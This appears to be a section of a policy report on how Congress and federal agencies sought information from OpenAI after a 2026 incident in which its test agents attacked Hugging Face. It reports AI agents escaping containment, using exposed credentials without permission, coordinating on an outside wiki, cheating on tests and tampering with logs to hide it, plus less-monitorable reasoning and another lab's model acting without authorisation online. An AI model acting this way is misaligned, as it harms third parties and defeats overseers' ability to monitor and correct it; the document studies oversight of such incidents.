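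### What came out after the reply

Later disclosures make it possible to check what OpenAI's reply of 31 August left out.

The wiki episode became public four days after the reply, and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about it for weeks. On any ordinary reading, agents that coordinate through a stranger's website are acting outside their authorised boundary, so the answer to Casar's question about the past year should have included the episode.

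On 16 September, 16 days after replying to Casar, OpenAI published its six cases of unexpected behaviour. By its own dates, it had discovered at least five of them before it replied. At least three of those five involved the sort of conduct his letter had asked about, such as using exposed credentials without permission or putting files on outside sites. OpenAI's reply neither described nor counted these cases.

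The third omission concerns Casar's sixth question, which asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned of such an incident. According to the House Democrats' letter of 29 October, which relied on New York Times reporting, two employees had done so months before the attack. They told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the August reply did not mention these warnings.

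The October letter was mainly about three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired. It also shows that Casar was still relying on the August reply two months later, which suggests that his 15 September deadline had not produced a much fuller reply.

None of this means that OpenAI lied to Congress. A company can leave a question in a request letter unanswered, and a reader of the reply cannot tell whether the company had nothing to report or preferred not to say.

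### The senators' letters of 9 September

Hawley wrote from a stronger position because he chairs the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management and announced a formal investigation. Reuters reported that he wanted answers to 16 questions by 1 October, along with records on OpenAI's policies and its handling of the agents.

MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) describes the six-page letter. Hawley asked how OpenAI had built the test environment, how the agents reached the internet and which models took part. He also asked for a complete timeline with timestamps, and for the reasons OpenAI had continued its tests after early signs of trouble and the outside investigators had received only limited access. Other questions deal with liability and the protection of critical infrastructure. Mother Jones adds that he asked about every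 incident since OpenAI's founding in which its agents had compromised test environments or outside systems.

His document requests go further than Casar's, covering source code, training materials, logs, internal communications, incident records and the agreements with the outside investigators. Neither OpenAI's report nor METR's fully explains why the tests continued after the alert of 27 June. Internal emails and messages from the two weeks before the attack would be the most direct evidence of the reason.

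Hawley accused OpenAI of knowingly letting the tests continue. MeriTalk points out that METR's assessment did not establish when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. OpenAI's report supports his claim better, because it records both the June alert and the advice to carry on, but it does not establish how much senior leaders knew.

He also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the main model in the attack, and that the investigators had been unable to query the model. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, takes the complaint to be about OpenAI's own technical report. The complaint fits METR's report at least as well, since OpenAI had cut details about the model from that report.

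Blumenthal wrote the same day and signed simply as a senator. His letter, Blumenthal (2026), has seven questions, most of them about things that outsiders had only just discovered:

- He asked for a list of all incidents in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, after an OpenAI employee told Time magazine that related incidents had "been happening for a while".
- He wanted to know which other websites the agents had used to coordinate. The researchers who found the wiki posts believed that OpenAI had known about them by June and had taken steps to cut off access.
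- He asked whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood Research any information.
- Two questions concerned GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had launched on 3 September. OpenAI had described it as "less monitorable" than its predecessors, and Blumenthal asked why the company had released it anyway.
- He asked when the board's safety and security committee had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations.

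The last question could have exposed internal disagreements that incident reports normally leave out. But Blumenthal relied heavily on information that was already public. His footnotes cite METR's report, a newspaper article, the researchers' website and social media posts. To learn about anything else, he had to ask the company for a list of all incidents and hope that it would be thorough.

OpenAI's spokesman responded publicly to the senators with a brief statement that the company had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report", according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). He gave this statement in response to both Hawley and Chris Van Hollen, although Van Hollen had instead asked for access for federal cybersecurity agencies. It is unclear whether OpenAI sent Hawley or Blumenthal anything more by their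 deadlines.

Blumenthal got a partial answer to his first question a week later, when OpenAI published its six cases. OpenAI had promised new disclosure standards on 5 September, four days before he wrote, so his letter probably didn't prompt the publication.

### Earlier letters to OpenAI

Members of Congress had been writing to OpenAI about safety for two years by then. In July 2024, five senators led by Brian Schatz asked about its safety practices and its agreements with employees. They also asked whether OpenAI would let government agencies test its next major model before release. Around the time the company replied, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, early access to that model. The senators may not have caused this, since talks with the institute were already under way, but they got a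 public commitment on a point they had raised.

On 1 August 2024, after whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Senator Chuck Grassley asked for copies of OpenAI's updated non-disclosure agreements, records of employees' requests to make disclosures and details of any SEC investigations, according to Longterm Wiki. About a week later two Massachusetts Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, asked OpenAI how it handled whistleblowers and conflicts of interest, as Manganis (2024) reported in *Dem Lawmakers Ask OpenAI To Disclose Safety Processes*.

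It is unclear what OpenAI gave lawmakers in response to their letters, but in October 2026 House Democrats again asked whether the company had punished employees for sharing safety concerns.

A letter in December 2025 came closer to incident reporting. Senators Katie Britt and Brian Schatz asked eight AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to commit to "timely, consistent disclosures" around model releases, according to the Office of Sen. Britt's *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025). Their main concern was chatbots that encouraged self-harm among children, rather than agents that escaped controls. Still, OpenAI had no consistent practice for disclosing misalignment until it published its framework nine months later.

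### What letters achieve

Letters are faster than bills or subpoenas and take little effort. Blumenthal sent his five days after the researchers published their findings on the wiki, and he didn't need anyone's permission.

Supporters of these letters also argue that the letters prompt companies to publish more. The evidence for this in 2026 is weak. OpenAI's report appeared two days after Casar's deadline, but METR's investigators had arrived at OpenAI's offices on 29 July, before any of the letters in the table, so the company was already preparing some kind of public account. The letters may have influenced its timing or level of detail. The reply to Casar added very little.

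The letters have been more useful for building a record. After OpenAI replied to Casar in writing in August, anyone could compare the reply with what came out later. The October letter did this to show that the reply had left out the employees' warnings. A letter can also protect evidence. The Next Web reported that 15 Republican state attorneys general had demanded that OpenAI preserve every record of the Hugging Face incident. That demand would make it harder for the company to explain a missing log if one of the attorneys general later went to court.

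Critics think letters let Congress appear to exercise oversight while it avoids legislation. Mother Jones said Hawley's investigation looked like "a mild concession to growing opposition toward the AI industry" and doubted that OpenAI would comply, given how it had treated the House request. Public Citizen called for an immediate congressional investigation in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), but it also complained that AI companies faced no legally binding standards for safety or transparency.

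The critics are right that the letters obtained little, but it is less clear that letters take the place of laws. Congress had failed to pass even narrow technology bills for years before any of these letters, and several senders were trying to pass laws at the same time. Blumenthal used his to promote a bill that would require independent audits, and Casar was sponsoring the House version of a bill to pause advanced AI development. For them, incomplete answers were also a reason to require full answers by law.

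Casar seems to have recognised the limits of a letter from the start. On the day he first wrote to OpenAI, he and other members also sent House Speaker Mike Johnson a letter, published by Casar's office, urging him to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. As members of the minority party, they could not call the hearings themselves, so this request also depended on the recipient's willingness to act.

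## Congressional subpoenas, hearings and contempt

A company that defies a congressional subpoena can end up in court, unlike one that ignores a letter. As of late 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a congressional committee subpoenaing a frontier developer over a safety incident. But in November 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, for information about the company's dealings with foreign governments over their rules on online speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025).

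### Authority to issue a subpoena

A congressional committee can compel anyone to answer only if its chamber has given it authority over the subject and it has a legislative purpose. The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations, but the Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that Congress needs the power to compel information in order to legislate. The Senate had been investigating the Justice Department's failure to prosecute corruption, and the Court upheld its arrest of the former attorney general's brother, a banker who had ignored its subpoenas. The senators had no particular bill in mind, but the Court presumed a legislative purpose because Congress could have passed laws on the subject.

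An inquiry into AI incidents would easily pass that test, since several members of Congress were writing bills on the subject in 2026.

*Watkins v. United States* (1957) limits the questions a committee can compel a witness to answer. A union organiser had refused to tell the House Committee on Un-American Activities about people he believed had left the Communist Party. The Supreme Court overturned his contempt conviction because the committee had not made clear how its questions related to its inquiry. The Court also said that Congress has no power to expose people's private affairs for the sake of exposure. A committee investigating OpenAI would therefore have to define its subject and connect each demand to it. The connection would be easy to show for internal messages about the alert of 27 June, but harder for some of the source code that Hawley requested in September.

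The rules on who can sign a subpoena differ between the two chambers. House rules let a committee delegate the decision to its chair, and most committees do, so Jordan could act without a vote. Senate committees more often require some agreement between the parties. Hawley's subcommittee belongs to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, whose long-standing rules let a chair issue a subpoena in any of three circumstances:

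- the senior member of the minority party approves
- that member does not object within 72 hours
- the committee's members vote for it.

The committee's subcommittees have generally followed the same pattern, while also notifying the leaders of the full committee. Hawley therefore probably needed only the consent of Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and the subcommittee's senior minority member. The committee's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations is an exception, because its chair has traditionally needed only to notify the minority.

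### From delivery to a contempt vote

A large company's lawyers will usually accept a subpoena on its behalf. The subpoena sets a date for handing over documents or testifying. Before then, the lawyers usually object to some of the requests and offer part of the material. Most disputes end in a bargain, in which committee staff may narrow the demand, agree on which documents they need first, or promise to keep some of them confidential.

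A company normally cannot sue to block a congressional subpoena. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), an antiwar group sued to stop a Senate subcommittee from getting its bank records. The Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which protects legislators from lawsuits over their legislative work, barred the suit. A company that considers a subpoena invalid usually has to refuse to comply and then defend the refusal when Congress tries to enforce it.

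If the committee rejects the company's objections and the company still refuses to comply, members can vote to recommend contempt. The full House or Senate must then approve the recommendation. A simple majority is enough in the House, but senators could filibuster it, and ending debate normally takes 60 votes.

*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) concerned House subpoenas to President Trump's accountants and banks. The Court set a stricter test for subpoenas seeking a president's personal papers, which would not help an AI company. But it also repeated that Congress may not subpoena anyone for the purpose of law enforcement. Lawmakers can uncover a crime while they study whether to change the law, but they cannot investigate simply to build a criminal case. OpenAI could cite this limit if a committee seemed more interested in proving that the company had broken hacking laws than in writing new ones.

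A committee can also subpoena other organisations that hold the evidence. METR, for example, wrote a private report for OpenAI containing many excerpts that METR could not publish. If METR kept a copy, its agreement with OpenAI would not be a valid reason to withhold the report from Congress. METR would also have less at stake than OpenAI in resisting the subpoena. However, developers might then stop inviting outside investigators, and Congress would lose a source that had given it more information than it got from any of its letters.

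### Three means of enforcement

The best-known penalty is criminal. Under 2 U.S.C. 192, anyone who wilfully defies a congressional subpoena, or refuses to answer a relevant question, commits a misdemeanour punishable by one to twelve months in jail. A company cannot go to jail, and its fine would normally be at most $200,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer. The penalty is therefore a more serious threat to a chief executive whom the committee has subpoenaed by name.

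After a chamber votes to hold a witness in criminal contempt, it refers the case to a federal prosecutor, but the Justice Department claims the right to decide whether to bring charges. Even a conviction may not produce any information. The House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol subpoenaed Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, in September 2021. The House held him in contempt within a month, a jury convicted him in July 2022, and he went to prison in July 2024. The committee had closed 18 months earlier without getting his testimony.

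A civil suit is a better way to get documents, because a judge can order the witness to comply and impose penalties until they do. Senate lawyers can sue under 28 U.S.C. 1365 without help from the Justice Department. That statute covers subpoenas to "any natural person" and to bodies acting under state law, but does not mention private companies, so a Senate committee that wanted OpenAI's logs would be safer addressing its subpoena to Altman or another executive who controls the logs.

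The House has no equivalent statute and relies on the general jurisdiction of the federal courts. In August 2019 it sued to compel testimony from Don McGahn, a former White House counsel. He testified in June 2021, after a new president had taken office and the parties had settled. The case raised questions about executive power that would not arise with a private company, but it shows how long a House suit can take.

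Congress can also detain a witness itself, the power the Court upheld in *McGrain*. It can hold the witness until they comply or the session ends. The Senate last used this power in the 1930s. An arrested AI executive would immediately ask a court for release, so detention would probably lead to litigation as well.

### What a company can withhold

Trade secrets have no special protection from a congressional subpoena. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it cut excerpts from METR's report, but that argument would not justify withholding the same text from a committee. A confidentiality agreement with a contractor or employee would not justify it either. A committee may agree to keep sensitive material private, but the Speech or Debate Clause would protect members who published it anyway as part of their official work, leaving the company little legal recourse.

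Attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications between lawyers and clients out of court, has a less certain status in Congress. Congress has traditionally claimed that it may decide case by case whether to accept the privilege. In *Mazars* (2020), however, the Supreme Court wrote that recipients of congressional subpoenas have long been understood to keep it. The remark was not necessary to the decision, but it strengthens companies' argument for the privilege.

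Companies often hire forensic investigators through outside lawyers, partly so that they can claim privilege over the findings. After an AI incident, a developer might therefore hand over its agents' raw logs but withhold the investigators' analysis of who ignored the warnings. The privilege does not cover underlying facts, so the company could not hide an ordinary staff message about an alert by sending a copy to a lawyer.

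Employees have a Fifth Amendment right to refuse to incriminate themselves, and they could plausibly use it if an AI agent had broken into someone else's computers. A company has no such right and must produce its records even if they incriminate it.

Lying to a congressional investigation carries up to five years in prison under the false statements law, even when the speaker is not under oath. Perjury, which requires an oath, has the same maximum. Destroying documents to obstruct a committee's inquiry is also a crime. These laws deter false answers, but they do not require a company to disclose information that nobody has requested. A subpoena for all records of boundary violations would leave OpenAI much less room for omissions than Casar's letter did.

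### The Backpage precedent

The Senate's dispute with Backpage, a classified advertising website, shows how long a determined company can resist. The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations was investigating sex trafficking through the site's adult section. Its staff first asked for a voluntary interview in April 2015, and the subcommittee began issuing subpoenas that summer.

| Date | Event | Days since the first subpoena |
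|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2015 | The subcommittee subpoenas Backpage for documents | 0 |
| 1 October 2015 | It withdraws that subpoena and sends a narrower one to the chief executive, Carl Ferrer | 86 |
| 19 November 2015 | Ferrer fails to appear at a hearing | 135 |
| 17 March 2016 | The Senate votes 96–0 to hold him in contempt and authorise a civil suit | 254 |
| 5 August 2016 | A federal judge orders him to produce the documents | 395 |
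| 13 September 2016 | The Supreme Court refuses to suspend the order | 434 |
| 10 January 2017 | The subcommittee holds a hearing on its finished report | 553 |

Ferrer argued that the First Amendment protected Backpage's editorial decisions, including how it screened advertisements. The subcommittee rejected his objections and ordered him to comply. He sent some documents but refused the requests about screening, which were the most important. The Senate then sued to enforce only three of the subpoena's eight requests, limiting the dispute to material it could easily justify demanding.

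After the judge ruled against him, Ferrer also tried to withhold documents under attorney-client privilege. The judge held that he had waived it by failing to claim it in time. Because the investigation had ended, an appeals court later dismissed the case as moot and set aside the rulings, but the subcommittee already had what it needed.

Backpage had presented itself as an ally in the fight against trafficking, but its internal records revealed that it had removed words suggesting that the person advertised was underage and then published the advertisements anyway. The company closed its adult section in the United States the night before the January hearing. At the hearing, Ferrer and his colleagues invoked the Fifth Amendment, so the senators learned far more from the company's records than from its executives.

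If a dispute with an AI developer moved at the same pace, a Senate subpoena issued on 1 February 2027 would lead to a contempt vote in October 2027 and a court order in March 2028. The company would lose its last request for a delay that April, and the committee would finish its report around August 2028.

Senators could save almost three months by starting with a narrow subpoena to an executive. An AI developer would also have a weaker free-speech argument for withholding logs of a break-in than Backpage had for withholding its editorial policies. But OpenAI has many more allies and far more money than Backpage, which the Senate voted against unanimously. A fully contested demand would probably take one to two years, while a negotiated agreement could produce the first documents within weeks.

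A delay of a year or more would hinder efforts to prevent a repeat more than efforts to establish what happened. OpenAI said it had deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face attack before METR finished its work, and it launched a new flagship model less than two months after the attack. If lawmakers won their case in 2028, the information they obtained would describe systems that the company had replaced long before.

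### The hearing of 30 September 2026

Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents three weeks after writing to OpenAI. He had invited Altman, who declined. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), OpenAI said that the invitation had arrived only five days before the hearing and that it had recently held dozens of meetings with members of both parties.

Five witnesses took the oath:

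- Chris Painter, president of METR
- Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour
- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University
- Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president at Dragos, a company that secures industrial systems
- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit.

Painter told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test and that only a minority of them joined the message board. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Painter described the break-in as an offshoot of a more ambitious effort. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide the cheating, including by interfering with logs.

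He asked the government and the companies to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well their safeguards work, and incidents in which agents behave in unwanted ways. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that several lawmakers supported his call for more public reporting of incidents.

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) made the sharpest complaint about access. He said that there had been several rogue groups of agents and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure, but that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one incident. He compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park while the owners refuse to discuss the other dinosaur escapes. His criticism of the scope is fair, since OpenAI and METR had agreed to exclude any broader pattern of incidents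 from the investigation.

Hobbhahn wanted independent evaluators to work inside companies while they develop models, and wanted developers to preserve the written reasoning that lets humans inspect what agents are doing. If a model's reasoning becomes unreadable, investigators who later subpoena its logs may still learn what the agent did, but much less about why. Hobbhahn told the senators that researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in a form that humans could not fully understand.

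Kim worried that companies might never report many incidents, which would leave policymakers unable to judge the scale of the problem. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, argued that voluntary promises were not enough. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, also asked the witnesses about options for incident reporting.

The main disagreement was over how strictly to regulate while competing with China. Republicans Joni Ernst and Rick Scott stressed the danger of falling behind, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared some of that concern. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that the Chinese government would tolerate rogue agents when it already severely restricts the internet. Hawley mostly pressed for legal liability, the subject of a bill he had announced the day before. MeriTalk reported that he also opposed letting AI companies help write the rules or exempting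 them from antitrust law.

The hearing ended without agreement on next steps. The senators could have demanded the facts about the Hugging Face attack, including why OpenAI let the test continue, regardless of their positions on China or their opposition to new limits on AI development.

### Sworn testimony and documents

The five witnesses testified under oath and were liable for perjury, but none could say from first-hand knowledge why OpenAI had let the test run. Kokotajlo had left the company before the incident, and Painter's organisation had not examined that decision.

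Altman would have been a more useful witness on some points. Senators could have asked him when he first learned of the message board and followed up if he avoided the question. House Democrats had wanted the same opportunity when they asked the Speaker for hearings in August. A company has less control over live questioning than over a written reply, and a clear public answer can commit it to a position.

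Still, an executive can truthfully say that he does not remember a decision or played no part in it. The staff who advised on 27 June that the test did not need to stop would probably know more than Altman, but committees tend to invite chief executives. Committee lawyers can also question lower-ranking employees privately in a deposition, with enough time to go through documents in detail.

Documents written at the time are usually better evidence of what people knew, because the writers did not yet know how the incident would end. If someone wrote that an alert looked harmless, the message could support OpenAI's claim that its leaders missed the alert's significance. A message would support Hawley's claim of recklessness if someone wrote that an alert looked serious but would delay a release.

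The agents' own records are harder to use. METR's investigators had more transcripts than they could read, and a committee with a handful of technical staff would have the same problem. The committee could start with the incident tickets and the on-call staff's messages, use those to choose which transcripts to read, and then question the people who made the decisions.

### Why no subpoena followed

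Members of the minority party cannot issue subpoenas, as The Next Web noted, so none of the House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in August could issue one.

Most Republican chairs had little inclination to use their powers. Trump rejected calls for tighter controls, and Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September that the US could lose the AI race with China if it made an emergency attempt to regulate the technology. Johnson preferred to have members meet AI executives, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. He and Trump met industry leaders privately on 29 September. Hawley held his hearing the next day without Altman.

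It is harder to explain why Hawley did not issue a subpoena, since he had opened a formal investigation and Kim seemed likely to support one. The most plausible reason is timing. Hawley's deadline for documents was 1 October, a month before the midterm elections, and committees normally wait to see what a company sends before they issue a subpoena. He also had little hope of enforcing one quickly, because a contempt resolution would have needed time on the Senate floor and votes from Republicans who were closer to Trump's position.

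OpenAI's partial cooperation may have helped it too. The company had published a long report and was meeting regularly with members, so a senator who wanted to avoid a confrontation could argue that it had not really refused.

The subpoenas reported in October came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. It sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Only Congress can compel the companies to testify before it, although CBS News suggested that the FTC could do so. The FTC can require testimony for its own investigation, and it has no general obligation to publish what it learns.

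### Committee control from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November. When the new Congress convenes on 3 January, they will have at least 258 of the 435 House seats and 56 Senate seats, including two held by allied independents, according to Outlook India's *A Third Impeachment?*. House subpoenas expire at the end of each Congress, so the new House chairs will need to issue their own. The Senate is a continuing body, so its investigations can more easily carry over.

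The parties had not settled most of the relevant chairs in the weeks after the election. The clearest case is Robert Garcia of California, whom NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) described as the expected chair of the House Oversight Committee. The senior Democrats on the other committees are the natural candidates to lead them, but party members still have to approve the choices:

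| Committee | Likely or possible chair | Position on AI or investigations |
|---|---|---|
| House Oversight | Robert Garcia (expected) | Plans investigations of the Trump administration |
| House Homeland Security | Bennie Thompson, senior Democrat | No announced demand to a developer |
| House Judiciary | Jamie Raskin, senior Democrat | No announced demand to a developer |
| Senate Commerce | Maria Cantwell, senior Democrat | Wants federal agencies to lead the testing of frontier models |
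| Senate Intelligence | Mark Warner, senior Democrat | Wants the National Security Agency to test powerful models before release |
| Senate Homeland Security | Open | — |

The last of these is open because Peters, its senior Democrat, is leaving the Senate. Murray and Miranda report in *After landslide win, Democrats now pressed to deliver on promises* that Abdul El-Sayed won the Michigan seat. Hawley will lose his subcommittee chair, and Kim is well placed to succeed him. Blumenthal may become more important than either, because he could again lead the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the panel that pursued Backpage. He chaired it in 2023 and 2024 and then became its senior Democrat. As chair, he could subpoena OpenAI for answers to the seven questions he sent it in September without a Republican's consent.

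None of the likely chairs appears to have publicly promised to subpoena an AI developer. Garcia's message after the election was "LAWYER UP", but his first 12 notices to preserve documents concerned matters such as the Trump family's business interests and alleged misconduct at the Department of Homeland Security. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Lawyer up’* (2026) predicted that Democrats would also scrutinise private industries, and named oil, insurance and pharmaceuticals. Any inquiry into AI will have to compete with those subjects for staff and hearing time.

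There are still reasons to expect more pressure on developers. The law firm Akin pointed out in *Congressional Investigations* (2024) that a minority party's inquiries tend to preview what it will investigate once it gains control. By that reasoning, the unanswered questions in Casar's letters are a likely starting point for a subpoena. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader and probable next Speaker, also promised in September that AI would be a priority.

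House Democrats will have the votes to hold a company in contempt, but a criminal case would depend on Trump's Justice Department. Senate Democrats could sue to enforce a subpoena without the department, as the Senate did against Ferrer. But if Republicans filibustered the resolution authorizing the suit, Democrats would need at least four Republican votes to end debate, and Hawley would be an obvious senator to ask.

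## Access to models and records for federal cybersecurity agencies

On 10 September 2026, a day after Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to have the company give technical information to NIST, the NSA and CISA, whose staff are better equipped to evaluate it than a senator's office. ABC News described the request as a call for immediate access to information that would let federal cybersecurity agencies assess the safety and risks of OpenAI's models.

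The letter was mainly about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched a week earlier. Van Hollen pointed out that OpenAI called Astra one of its safest models even though its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, was harder to monitor than before. According to the Chinese outlet Jiemian News, he asked OpenAI to state publicly:

- what standard of risk it had applied when it approved Astra for release
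- whether it had evaluated Astra together with US government agencies
- whether similar incidents had occurred since the Hugging Face attack and the German wiki episode.

He asked for a reply by 17 September. He wrote that OpenAI should immediately stop offering its models to the public if it could not show that they were monitorable enough.

Van Hollen asked for information about the models rather than access to them. In his press release, carried by Targeted News Service, he called for a "Risk Assessment of AI Capabilities", so he seems to have been more concerned with what Astra might do next than with what had happened in July.

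He had no power to compel an answer, and NIST, the NSA and CISA had little. NIST writes standards and does not regulate companies. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. CISA has some narrow subpoena powers, for example to identify the owners of vulnerable equipment in critical infrastructure. None of the three had a general right to inspect a developer's models or records.

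OpenAI responded publicly with the same brief statement it gave about Hawley's letter. The statement did not mention access for agencies. It is unclear whether the company sent the agencies anything. The six cases it published on 16 September, a day before Van Hollen's deadline, did not settle his third question, because OpenAI had discovered all the dated cases by 9 August.

Altman had already partly answered the second question. Before the launch, he called the administration's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process", according to *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, a summary by the news aggregator AInauten. Some kind of federal review therefore seems to have taken place, but his remark does not show which agency ran it, what the agency could examine or what it found.

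### Levels of access

"Access" can mean anything from reading a company's report to holding a copy of its model. Each level answers different questions about a past incident:

| Access | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written report | The developer's chronology and explanation | Anything the developer overlooked or left out |
| Incident logs | What each agent did and which systems it reached | Staff decisions, and actions that the logs did not capture or that agents disguised |
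| Use of the released model | Whether the public version still behaves in a similar way | The behaviour of unreleased models |
| Testing with safeguards switched off | What the model can do, and tends to do, when nothing blocks it | Whether it did so on a particular day |
| Training records | Which behaviour the developer rewarded, and early signs of trouble | Events in later tests or after release |
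| Weights | How the same model responds when investigators recreate the incident | The original actions, which the weights do not record |

Logs would probably have been most useful to an agency in July. Shortly after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, a reporter asked Altman whether OpenAI might have hacked other systems. He replied, "I mean there could be, yeah", the Free Press Journal reported. OpenAI later said that its models had also used exposed credentials to get into accounts on four other public services, MeriTalk reported. An agency with the logs could have looked for other victims itself. If the logs went back to June, it might also have found the activity on Australia's Medicare portal, which the Australian government did not hear about until September.

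The agency would need to run its own searches to do this. If it had received only the transcripts that OpenAI first selected for METR, it would have seen much less of the attack, even if every transcript was genuine.

Hawley wrote that an unreleased internal OpenAI model was involved in 95% of the attack activity, according to MeriTalk. CISA staff would have learned very little from testing the public version of ChatGPT, because they would not have encountered that model.

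Training records could help explain why the agents were so persistent when they faced impossible tasks. An agency with the records could check whether OpenAI had rewarded similar behaviour earlier.

An agency that held the weights could query a model that its developer had deactivated, such as the main model in the Hugging Face attack. To rerun an incident, it would also need the original instructions, software tools and test environment, and the model might still act differently. Holding a second copy of the weights would also be a serious security risk, because it would give thieves another target. For most purposes, the agency could test the model on the developer's own servers, provided the developer did not control which questions it asked.

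All of these levels of access are less useful if a model's reasoning is hard to read. Blumenthal complained that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the July failures and then made its newest model "even less auditable". If Astra's written reasoning does not reliably reflect what it is doing, an agency could have every log from an incident and still struggle to explain what happened.

### Agreements with NIST's testing centre

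In August 2024, about five weeks after the letter from Brian Schatz and his colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before release (Feiner, *OpenAI and Anthropic will share their models with the US government*).

The institute was part of NIST and became CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI models, in 2025. It cannot require a developer to take part.

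President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defence, to require developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests. It did not give officials a right to run their own tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Voluntary testing has found real problems. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. In some circumstances, an attacker could have combined them with other weaknesses to take control of the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Such a fast fix is a good argument for cooperation, since a company has little reason to resist a tester who is helping it secure a product.

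However, CAISI found a weakness before anyone was known to have exploited it. A developer may be less eager to discuss an incident that has already happened.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump's Executive Order 14409 extended the voluntary approach. MeriTalk reported that the order directed agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Officials could therefore see a model well before the public does. The order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

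A company therefore breaks no rule by declining to submit a model. Judging by the order's published terms, it also breaks no rule if it submits a model without disclosing what happened in training.

The agencies had 60 days to produce the framework. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* cites an Axios report that the White House met this deadline but had not said publicly what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The Free Press Journal cites a CNBC report that Altman had already seen a proposed version. Consulting the companies that have to use a testing system is reasonable, but outsiders could not tell whether the framework covered incidents.

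Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask how the system worked. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office, they asked which officials evaluated the risks of models and decided on their release, and what part the Commerce Department, CAISI, the NSA, CISA and NIST each played. They requested an unclassified response within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. CyberScoop reported that none of the recipients immediately responded to a request for comment.

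The senators had reason to ask about legal authority. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any power to license models, his administration made Anthropic suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. The restriction led to a worldwide shutdown of both models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. CyberScoop reported that the government based the restriction on a concern it had not disclosed, later described as a narrow finding about a jailbreak, a way to get a model past its safeguards. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with officials.

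The episode complicates the claim that federal review is voluntary. A developer may choose whether to share a model, but the government can later restrict it, perhaps using what it learned from having access. That could make developers more cautious about what they share, but it could also persuade them to cooperate early, before officials act on less complete information.

### Testing by the UK AI Security Institute

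Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, also depends on developers' consent because it has no statutory power to demand a model. It has still had fairly deep access. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had given the institute versions of its models with some guardrails removed and let it read the reasoning of the system that monitors for dangerous biological requests. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

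The institute's August 2026 report on an Anthropic model's unauthorised actions online is the best example so far of a government using access to a model to publicly reveal unwanted behaviour. The institute did not have to wait for Anthropic to notice the problem or decide whether to disclose it.

The institute could not have found Anthropic's visa applications or the false police tip in the same way, because they happened during Anthropic's internal work. A test by the institute might have shown that a model was inclined to use live websites without permission, but not that it had already done so. Officials would still have needed Anthropic's logs to learn the dates and recipients.

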